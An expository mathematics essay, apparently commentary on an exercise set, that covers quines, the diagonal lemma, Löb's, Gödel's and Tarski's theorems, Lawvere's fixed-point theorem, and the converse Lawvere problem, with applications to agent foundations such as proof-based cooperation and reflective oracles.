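The string s is a template for the whole program, with %r marking where s itself belongs. The second line replaces %r with a quoted copy of s and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single % sign.) A template filled with its own text corresponds to g(y)(y).

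In exercise 8 the program must apply a function f to its source before printing. If f reverses strings, you can change the second line to `print((s % s)[::-1])` and update the template to match. Some solvers took shortcuts. One remarked that the empty program is already a quine in many languages, then submitted a program that opens its own file and prints the contents, which produces the right output but avoids the construction. Another used a Python library to look up source code, and got the reversed source of f instead of the whole program's.

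Both exercises follow from Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that for every computable function Q(p, y), there is a program p that outputs Q(p, y) on input y. Taking Q(p, y) = p gives a quine, and taking Q(p, y) = f(p) gives exercise 8. One solver derived the theorem from Rogers's version: if r is a total computable function that rewrites programs, then some program n does exactly what r(n) does.

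To prove Rogers's version, let d(x) be the text of a program that, on input y, runs x on x and then runs the resulting program on y. This text can always be computed in finite time, even if the program it describes never halts. Let e be a program that computes r(d(x)) from x. Then d(e) runs e on e, obtains r(d(e)), and runs that on y, so n = d(e) behaves the same as r(n). Their texts may still differ. For instance, r could add a comment to the end of every program, which changes the text without affecting what the program does.

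### The diagonal lemma

A formula of arithmetic can take another formula's Gödel number as input, but not the formula itself. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula φ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that arithmetic proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the Gödel number of ψ.

Yanofsky proves it with a computable function D that takes the number of a formula B(x) to the number of the sentence B(⌜B⌝). Let G(x) be the formula φ(D(x)), and let ψ be G(⌜G⌝), which is φ(D(⌜G⌝)). Since D(⌜G⌝) is the number of G(⌜G⌝), it equals ⌜ψ⌝, so ψ is equivalent to φ(⌜ψ⌝).

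One posted solution skipped this step and defined ψ as "for every x, if x = ⌜ψ⌝ then φ(x)". Another reader objected that this definition is circular, because ⌜ψ⌝ has no value until ψ is defined. The lemma avoids this circularity because ψ contains the Gödel number of G, which is already fixed, rather than its own.

Exercise 9 is a restricted version of the lemma, and its notation confused several people. Syn(A, B) is the set of functions from A to B that insert the Gödel number of their input into a fixed formula. The exercise uses Syn(S₁×S₁, S₀), and one reader asked how S₁×S₁, a set of pairs, could be a set of sentences. Someone replied in the thread that such a function inserts two Gödel numbers into a formula with two inputs.

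The exercise also restricts S₁ to formulas with one unbounded "for all", which ranges over every number, and any number of bounded quantifiers, which range only up to some limit. A solver who had finished the proof said they had barely used the restriction and asked what it was for. Part of the reason for it is that "not provable" has this form, so exercise 10 can apply exercise 9 to it. Yanofsky writes the formula as (∀y)¬Prov(y, x), which means that no number y codes a proof of the sentence numbered x. Checking a single y needs only bounded quantifiers.

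This explains why S₁ must be large enough, but it must also be small enough for the exercise's substitution function to exist. That function has to be a single formula that holds of ⌜χ⌝ and n exactly when χ holds of n. Such a formula exists for S₁ and has the same quantifier form as the formulas in S₁. A formula that did this for all of arithmetic would define truth, which exercise 12 shows is impossible. The restriction also excludes the flip, since negating a "for all" formula gives a "there exists" formula, which need not be equivalent to anything in S₁. The general lemma doesn't need the restriction because D only computes the numbers of sentences, not whether they are true.

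### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Let Bew(ψ) be the sentence of arithmetic that expresses that ψ is provable in Peano arithmetic. Exercise 11 supplies three facts:

- (a) If Peano arithmetic proves ψ, it also proves Bew(ψ).
- (b) It proves Bew(ψ) → Bew(Bew(ψ)).
- (c) It proves Bew(χ → ζ) → (Bew(χ) → Bew(ζ)).

Fact (a) requires a proof of ψ. Peano arithmetic does not in general prove ψ → Bew(ψ), and one solver who used this implication kept getting "proofs" that arithmetic proves itself inconsistent.

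By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves Bew(ψ) → ψ, then it proves ψ. Assume that it proves Bew(ψ) → ψ. It then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (Bew(L) → ψ), for some sentence L, by the diagonal lemma applied to "if x is provable, then ψ".
2. Bew(L → (Bew(L) → ψ)), by (a) from line 1.
3. Bew(L) → Bew(Bew(L) → ψ), by (c) from line 2.
4. Bew(L) → (Bew(Bew(L)) → Bew(ψ)), by (c) applied to the right side of line 3.
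5. Bew(L) → Bew(ψ), from line 4, since (b) gives Bew(L) → Bew(Bew(L)).
6. Bew(L) → ψ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, from lines 1 and 6.
8. Bew(L), by (a) from line 7.
9. ψ, from lines 6 and 8.

For example, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent to Bew(H). Peano arithmetic proves Bew(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Löb's theorem also lets programs cooperate based on proofs about each other.

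Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when ψ is the contradiction 0 = 1. The sentence ¬Bew(0 = 1) expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Since Peano arithmetic refutes 0 = 1, this sentence is equivalent to Bew(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic proved it, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

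*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can therefore prove Löb's theorem first. Garrabrant and Eisenstat put Gödel's theorem first, as exercise 10, and introduce the three facts only in exercise 11. One reader tried exercise 10 without them, made no progress, and suspected that the exercise needed them. The reader argued that nothing up to that point distinguishes Peano arithmetic from Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system without induction.

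The suspicion was right, because Exercise 10 assumes only that the formula ¬Bew holds of exactly the sentences that are not provable, which is not enough. Yanofsky also discusses a formula of Rosser's that gives a different definition of provability: a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller Gödel number proves its negation. If arithmetic is consistent, the same sentences count as provable under both definitions. Yet Peano arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable under Rosser's definition. Let p be the Gödel number of a proof of 0 ≠ 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a number above p does not count, and Peano arithmetic can check that none of the finitely many numbers below p encodes such a proof. With this formula in place of Bew, arithmetic would prove its own "consistency". Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, describes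 this sensitivity to the choice of encoding as the reason the second theorem "remains mysterious", in contrast to the first.

Exercise 9 yields Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by giving a sentence γ that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. If Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, it cannot prove γ. Then γ is true, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove ¬γ either. The three facts connect γ to exercise 10. Peano arithmetic proves that γ is equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, as the Alignment Forum's page *fixed point theorem of provability logic* shows.

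### Tarski's theorem

Exercise 12 is to show that no formula φ satisfies φ(⌜ψ⌝) ↔ ψ for every sentence ψ, which means that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The diagonal lemma applied to ¬φ gives a sentence ψ equivalent to ¬φ(⌜ψ⌝), so φ(⌜ψ⌝) ↔ ψ fails for this ψ. One solver found this much easier than expected. Another noted that the argument has two versions, depending on whether φ(⌜ψ⌝) ↔ ψ is supposed to be true or provable. The version for truth also assumes that arithmetic proves only true sentences, so that the equivalence from the diagonal lemma is true.

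Tarski's theorem also resolves a paradox that Yanofsky leaves open. He applies the diagonal lemma to "if the sentence numbered x, then A", obtains a sentence C equivalent to C → A, and from it derives A, for any A. He suspects that the lemma needs some restriction. But the lemma applies only to formulas of arithmetic, and this isn't one, because turning the number x back into an assertion takes a truth formula, which arithmetic doesn't have. With Bew in place of truth, the formula exists and the argument becomes the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof needs the extra assumption Bew(ψ) → ψ, whereas the corresponding statement for truth would hold automatically.

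### The theorem behind the exercises

Exercise 13, the last, only asks solvers to think about how the others are related. One solver who wrote out all the others marked it "TODO". Lawvere's name does not appear in the exercises but comes up in the discussion post, where Garrabrant reduces the whole family to one formula: if g(x) = f(x(x)), then g(g) = f(g(g)). Each exercise has its own version of x(x) and of f.

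| Exercises | x(x) | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whether x belongs to its own set g(x) | swap yes and no | a missing subset |
| 4, 5 | the answer for program x on input x | swap true and false | no program decides halting |
| 6 | the point g(x)(x) of the circle | half turn | a missing continuous function |
| 7, 8 | template x filled with its own text | print or reverse | a program that processes its own source |
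| 9, 11 | formula x applied to its own number | the formula φ | a sentence equivalent to φ(⌜ψ⌝) |
| 12 | formula x applied to its own number | "not true" | no formula defines truth |

The untyped lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which every expression is a function that can take any expression as input, so Garrabrant's formula needs no encoding there. A solver who tried exercise 3 in this language, with the identity as the surjection, arrived at (λs. f(s s))(λs. f(s s)). This is the Y combinator, which programmers can use to define recursive functions.

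Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted in 2006) proves the general theorem in category theory. A category consists of objects and maps that can be composed, such as spaces and continuous functions. It is cartesian closed if it has products A×B, an object 1 that behaves like a single point, and, for all A and Y, an object Y^A that behaves like a function space. A point of A is a map from 1 to A. A map g from A to Y^A is weakly point-surjective if for every map f from A to Y there is a point x of A with g(x)(a) = f(a) at every point a of A. If such a g exists in a cartesian closed category, every map from Y to itself has a fixed point. The proof is the one from exercise 3.

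The conclusion of Lawvere's theorem can fail if a sequence only approximates every function instead of containing it. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives an example with functions from the natural numbers to the circle. There is a sequence of these functions that contains arbitrarily close approximations to every such function on any finite set of inputs, but a rotation of the circle has no fixed point. The diagonal function differs from the nth function in the sequence at input n, and an approximation on finitely many inputs may leave n out.

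Lawvere derives Cantor's theorem, Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first theorem. For Gödel's first theorem, he shows that if a consistent theory decided every sentence, its provability formula would define truth. He does not derive Gödel's second theorem, and he warns in an appendix added later that it may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. This fits exercise 10, where the common construction supplies the sentence L but the rest of Löb's proof depends on facts (a) to (c). Ikeda, building on a 2023 dissertation by Ramesh, proves Löb's theorem in a categorical setting by formalising how a theory can contain a copy of itself, then applying a generalised fixed point theorem twice.

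Yanofsky restated Lawvere's theorem in 2003 using only sets and functions, for readers who know no category theory. He also showed that the changed entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. In the table at the start of this section, changing the second entry of g(1), the third of g(2) and the first of g(3) gives 1, 0, 1, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference then plays any real role, and leaves the question open. In this example, renumbering the rows puts the changed entries back on the diagonal, so whether a row "refers to itself" depends only on how the rows are numbered.

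Lawvere noticed that his theorem doesn't need function spaces if g is written as a function of two inputs. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) adds in a footnote that the proof needs less than ordinary products, and Roberts (2021) works this out in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*. One of his examples allows only functions on countably infinite sets that take each value finitely many times. This excludes the projection that sends (a, b) to a, since infinitely many pairs share the same a, and without projections A×A is not a product in Lawvere's sense. But if F is an allowed function from pairs to natural numbers, then the function sending a to F(a, a) + 1 is also allowed, and it differs from every row of F.

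Roberts also drops the requirement that g reach every function. f has a fixed point as long as g reaches the one function h(s) = f(g(s)(s)). This is enough for the diagonal lemma, which for a given φ only needs the single formula φ(D(x)) to exist. Roberts finds that Yanofsky loses no real generality by using sets, because Lawvere's theorem concerns only the points of each object, and these form a set.

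## Uses in agent foundations and the converse Lawvere problem

### What the theorems do for agents

In the discussion post, Garrabrant lists work in agent foundations that uses fixed point theorems. Löb's theorem limits self-trust. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over control to a successor that works the same way. To rely on the successor's proofs, the agent would like to prove Bew(ψ) → ψ for every ψ, but if it could, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove every ψ, including false ones. It can trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last.

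Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that the other cooperates. Let A be the sentence that the first program cooperates, and B the sentence that the second does. Then A is equivalent to Bew(B), and B to Bew(A). If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by these equivalences both are true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves Bew(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

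Kakutani's theorem gives a partial way around Tarski's result that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. A probabilistic truth predicate assigns a probability P(ψ) to every sentence ψ, including sentences about P. Whenever a < P(ψ) < b, P must give probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(ψ) < b". Suppose G is a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2", so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) > 1/2", so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) = 1/2, and P gives probability 1/2 to the sentence "P(G) < 1/2". The proof that such a P exists maps each assignment to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true sentence of the required form about it. Kakutani's theorem then gives an assignment that belongs to its own set.

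A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences as if they were prices in a market, and it uses Brouwer's theorem to set those prices. A trader buys or sells an amount of each sentence that depends continuously on the prices. The map that adds the amount bought (negative for a sale) to each price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1 is therefore continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point the trader buys only at price 1 and sells only at price 0, so it cannot profit whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to a fixed point.

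Garrabrant cautions that topological fixed points can be arbitrary and hard to find. The bank in section 1 might fail with probability 0.9 if the forecast is 0.9 and with probability 0.05 if the forecast is 0.05, so accuracy alone does not favour either forecast. Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023) proposes a decision rule for such cases. An agent whose beliefs affect the events they describe adopts the self-consistent belief with the highest expected utility. Fixed points are also still used in the theory of games between learning agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles, described below, to build a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

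### A space of agents

The converse Lawvere problem is whether some topological space X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. Garrabrant posed it in March 2017 and republished it with the exercises.

The motivating example is a space X of agents. Each agent has two possible actions and may randomise, so its policy is a function from observations to [0,1] that gives the probability of the first action. If an agent observes only one other agent, its possible observations are the points of X, and a function f from X to [0,1]^X takes each agent to its policy. Garrabrant wants f to be continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes a small change in its policy, and surjective, so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

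Exercise 6 of the diagonalization set rules out such a table for the circle, so any proposed construction that would also work for the circle must contain a mistake. The argument for the circle fails for [0,1] because, by Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. For example, the flip from p to 1 − p fixes 1/2, so the flipped diagonal can be a row of the table as long as that row's entry on the diagonal is 1/2. If X exists, Lawvere's theorem gives a new proof of the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem, which was Garrabrant's second reason for asking.

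That hope is older than the exercises. Andrej Bauer asked about the case where X is the real line in *On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (2007), on the blog Mathematics and Computation. A commenter replied that no such surjection exists, and the response agreed that the existence claim is false ("Yes, of course it is").

A surjection may not exist even when Lawvere's theorem doesn't rule it out. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* covers a parallel case, with order-preserving functions between partially ordered sets. Every order-preserving function from {0 ≤ 1} to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem doesn't rule out an order-preserving surjection from some partially ordered set Y onto the order-preserving functions from Y to {0 ≤ 1}. Trimble proves by other means that no such surjection exists.

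Continuity also limits the agents. In matching pennies, a player who wants the coins to match should play heads against an opponent who plays heads more than half the time, and tails against one who plays heads less than half the time. As one reader pointed out, this best reply is discontinuous, so a continuous agent cannot play it against every opponent.

### FairBot and UnfairBot

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) poses a stronger problem, which is whether some X has a ubiquitous function from X to [0,1]^X. A continuous function f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous function g from X to Y, f(x) = g(x) for some x. For example, the identity function on [0,1] is ubiquitous because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. Every ubiquitous function is surjective, because g can be any constant function.

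Let f_A(B) be the probability that agent A cooperates with agent B. If f is only surjective, then for any agent A there is an agent A′ that treats every opponent B as B treats A, because f_B(A) depends continuously on B. To get an agent that treats every opponent as the opponent treats *it*, A′ would have to be A. This is where ubiquity comes in. For each agent B, let g_B be the policy that cooperates with A with probability f_A(B). The map from B to g_B is continuous, so f agrees with it at some agent, which Garrabrant calls FairBot (FB):

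f_FB(A) = g_FB(A) = f_A(FB) for every agent A.

FairBot cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. In Garrabrant's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is twice the other player's probability of cooperating, minus its own. An opponent that cooperates with probability p therefore gets 2p − p = p, so it does best by always cooperating.

The same argument with 1 − f_A(B) gives UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. If FairBot cooperates with probability p against UnfairBot, then UnfairBot cooperates with probability 1 − p. FairBot matches its opponent's probability, so p = 1 − p and both cooperate with probability 1/2. If agents had to either cooperate or defect with certainty, the definitions of FairBot and UnfairBot would contradict each other in this game.

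FairBot's equation doesn't determine how it plays against itself, since f_FB(FB) = f_FB(FB) holds for any value. The proof-based programs above cooperate in this case because of Löb's theorem, but a topological FairBot might defect against its own copy, an instance of the arbitrariness that Garrabrant warned about.

### Spaces that do not work

David Simmons proved three negative theorems in the discussion of the problem. In all three, the table is a function of two inputs, f(x, y), and the question is whether its rows can include every function of a given kind.

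The first theorem concerns metric spaces and uniformly continuous functions. A function is uniformly continuous if, for each ε, the same δ works at every point of the space. If f is uniformly continuous, there is a δ such that no row changes by 1/2 or more between points closer than δ. If X has two distinct points a and b closer than δ, the function min(1, d(x, a)/d(a, b)) is uniformly continuous but is 0 at a and 1 at b, so it is not a row. If X has no such points, every function on X is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

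The second theorem requires only uniform continuity on bounded sets. The agents within distance n of some centre still share a limit on how fast their policies vary, but this limit may loosen as n grows. Simmons uses a sequence of ever closer pairs of points to build one function that breaks all these limits. The third theorem covers ordinary continuity on locally compact Polish spaces, which include the real line and n-dimensional space. A Polish space is separable and has a complete metric, and it is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood. Such a space has a metric in which closed bounded sets are compact. Continuous functions are uniformly continuous on compact sets, so the second theorem applies.

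Simmons read this as a limit on resources, meaning that an agent can only carry out policies that rely on distinctions it can make. Suppose agents are infinite strings of bits, and consider the policies that always or never cooperate depending on the opponent's first n bits. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, so some two agents with different policies must share their first 2ⁿ − 1 bits. For n = 10, telling apart all agents with different policies therefore requires reading at least 1,024 bits.

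Another reader thought that the real line with the whole numbers removed would work, but found the mistake and proved instead that no manifold works, and neither does any union of countably many manifolds inside a metric space. To prove this, the reader covered X with countably many compact pieces. Each piece has a compact image in the function space, and compact sets in that space are too small for countably many of them to cover it. This result also excludes the rational numbers, which are not locally compact.

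Eisenstat showed that f cannot be a homeomorphism, a continuous bijection with a continuous inverse. If f were a homeomorphism, the agent that Lawvere's proof constructs for each function would depend continuously on that function, and so would the resulting fixed point. Exercise 8 of the topological set shows that fixed points cannot be chosen continuously in this way.

Several readers suggested domain theory, which supplies spaces D that are homeomorphic to their own function space D^D. Such a space would solve the problem if it also contained [0,1] as a retract, meaning that a continuous map sends D onto a copy of [0,1] inside D and fixes every point of the copy. The standard examples contain no such retract. They have a least element, representing no information, and the only open set that contains it is the whole space, so every continuous function from such a space to [0,1] is constant.

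### McCallum's preprint

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that no such X exists. McCallum had earlier announced a positive answer but withdrew it after Alex Mennen found a problem.

The argument uses two weak systems of axioms. RCA₀ allows, roughly, only what a computer could construct from given data. WKL₀ adds that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. McCallum supposes that X exists and works in a collection S of sets of natural numbers that satisfies RCA₀ but not WKL₀. He cites a textbook theorem that Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to WKL₀ over RCA₀, and concludes that S contains a continuous function from [0,1] to itself with no fixed point in S. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so the surjection should provide a fixed point in S, which is a contradiction.

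However, S contains a fixed point for every such function. Let f be a continuous function from [0,1] to itself, coded in S. If f fixes a rational number, that number is in S. If not, f(q) − q is non-zero at every rational q, and a program can find its sign by computing f(q) accurately enough. The program can then halve the interval repeatedly, always keeping a half where the sign changes. These intervals shrink to a fixed point computable from f, which is therefore in S. Computable functions without computable fixed points need at least two dimensions. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) notes that the classical example, due to Orevkov, acts on the square.

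The proof therefore fails as written, but this does not show that its conclusion is false. Moving the argument to the square would not repair it, because the argument would at best exclude surjections from X onto the continuous functions from X to the square. That is a weaker result than excluding surjections onto the continuous functions from X to [0,1], since dropping one coordinate turns a surjection of the first kind into one of the second.

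McCallum also gives a positive result that puts two topologies on one set. The finer one, A′, represents the agents as they act, and the coarser one, A″, represents the agents as others observe them. A continuous surjection from A′ onto [0,1]^A″ is easy to find. There are as many continuous functions from [0,1] to itself as there are points in [0,1], so one can take A″ = [0,1] and make every subset of A′ open. Keeping the diagonal function continuous on A″ is harder. Higuchi (2025) explains in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that, to ensure this, McCallum requires any function into [0,1] that depends continuously on an agent's policy and its position in A″ to be continuous on A″.

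This condition is too strong for the spaces McCallum chose, so the positive theorem fails as stated. For any fixed policy, the greatest difference between that policy and agent x's is a function of the required kind, so the condition makes it continuous on A″. Since this holds for every fixed policy, the surjection itself is continuous on A″. McCallum's A″ is a compact space of bit strings, so [0,1]^A″ would have to be compact. It isn't, because the functions that return different bits are all at distance 1 from one another.

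Nobody raised either objection when McCallum announced the preprint in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* (2020). Mennen made the only correction there, to a side remark about computational complexity. The second edition of Higuchi's survey (October 2026) reports the impossibility claim without reproducing the proof. No later proof or example seems to have appeared, from people or from AI. As of December 2026, both the original problem and the ubiquitous version are best regarded as open.

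### Reflective oracles instead of a space

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) replaces continuity with computability. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program i, on input n, output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the answer must be yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

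A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. The oracle therefore has to answer yes with probability 1/2, which makes the program output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which random answers are allowed. Kakutani's theorem shows that a single oracle can be consistent about all programs.

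In *Hyperreal Brouwer*, the fourth republished post, Garrabrant explains Kakutani's theorem as Brouwer's theorem over the hyperreals, a number system with infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. A vertical jump in a graph becomes a continuous but infinitely steep climb. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point, and rounding off the infinitely small part of that point gives the fixed point that Kakutani's theorem guarantees.

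The oracle also gets around the problem that some programs never halt, which stops ordinary programs from listing all total functions. Eisenstat uses binary search to convert any program into one that halts with probability 1. The new program uses the oracle to check whether the old one outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then tosses a coin. If the answer is no, it either outputs 0 or repeats the procedure on the interval from 0 to 1/2, depending on the coin. If the answer is yes, it either outputs 1 or repeats the procedure on the interval from 1/2 to 1. Suppose the old program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The first answer is no, so the new program outputs 0 half the time and continues the other half. Since 0.3 is 60% of the way from 0 to 1/2, it outputs 1 with probability 0.6 if it continues. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the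 same as the old program's. Each round ends the process with probability 1/2, so the chance of running forever is 0.

Let row i of a table give the probability that the converted program i outputs 1 on each input. The table is computable with the oracle, and its rows include every function from the natural numbers to [0,1] that is computable with the oracle. The ubiquitous version follows from Kleene's recursion theorem, so a true FairBot exists among these programs.

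This gives up the topological space. The agents are program numbers with no useful notion of nearness, the policies are those computable with the oracle rather than all continuous ones, and no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly. Eisenstat derives Brouwer's theorem from the table but notes that the derivation is circular, since the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem. He finds the model "equally satisfying" for studying reflective agents and says that the topological questions remain open. Garrabrant had already suspected that reflective oracles may offer everything one would want from such a space except simplicity.

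Eisenstat expected that a category similar to the effective topos, a mathematical universe built from computable functions, could turn his analogy into an instance of Lawvere's theorem. Bauer and Hanson have since built a topos that comes close to doing this. In it, there is a surjection from the natural numbers N onto [0,1]^N, and Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension follows from Lawvere's. The functions from N to the circle remain uncountable there, because nontrivial rotations have no fixed points.

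Their starting point is a sequence of real numbers in [0,1] that Joseph Miller discovered. Many bit strings encode the same sequence, and a program's output may depend on which one it reads. In Miller's sequence μ, if program n computes the same number in [0,1] from every encoding of μ, then that number is the nth term. Cantor's procedure for finding a number missing from a sequence does not refute this, because its result depends on the encoding. The proof that μ exists maps each sequence a to the set of sequences whose nth term, for every n, lies in the smallest interval containing everything program n might compute from encodings of a. An infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem then gives a sequence μ that belongs to its own set.

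McCallum's informal reason for thinking the surjection impossible was that it would have to encode everything non-constructive about finding Brouwer's fixed points. In this topos the surjection does encode it, because its construction uses Kakutani's theorem. The result does not answer Garrabrant's question, which concerns topological spaces in ordinary mathematics. The topos's logic lacks the law of excluded middle, and outside the topos, N has no surjection onto [0,1].
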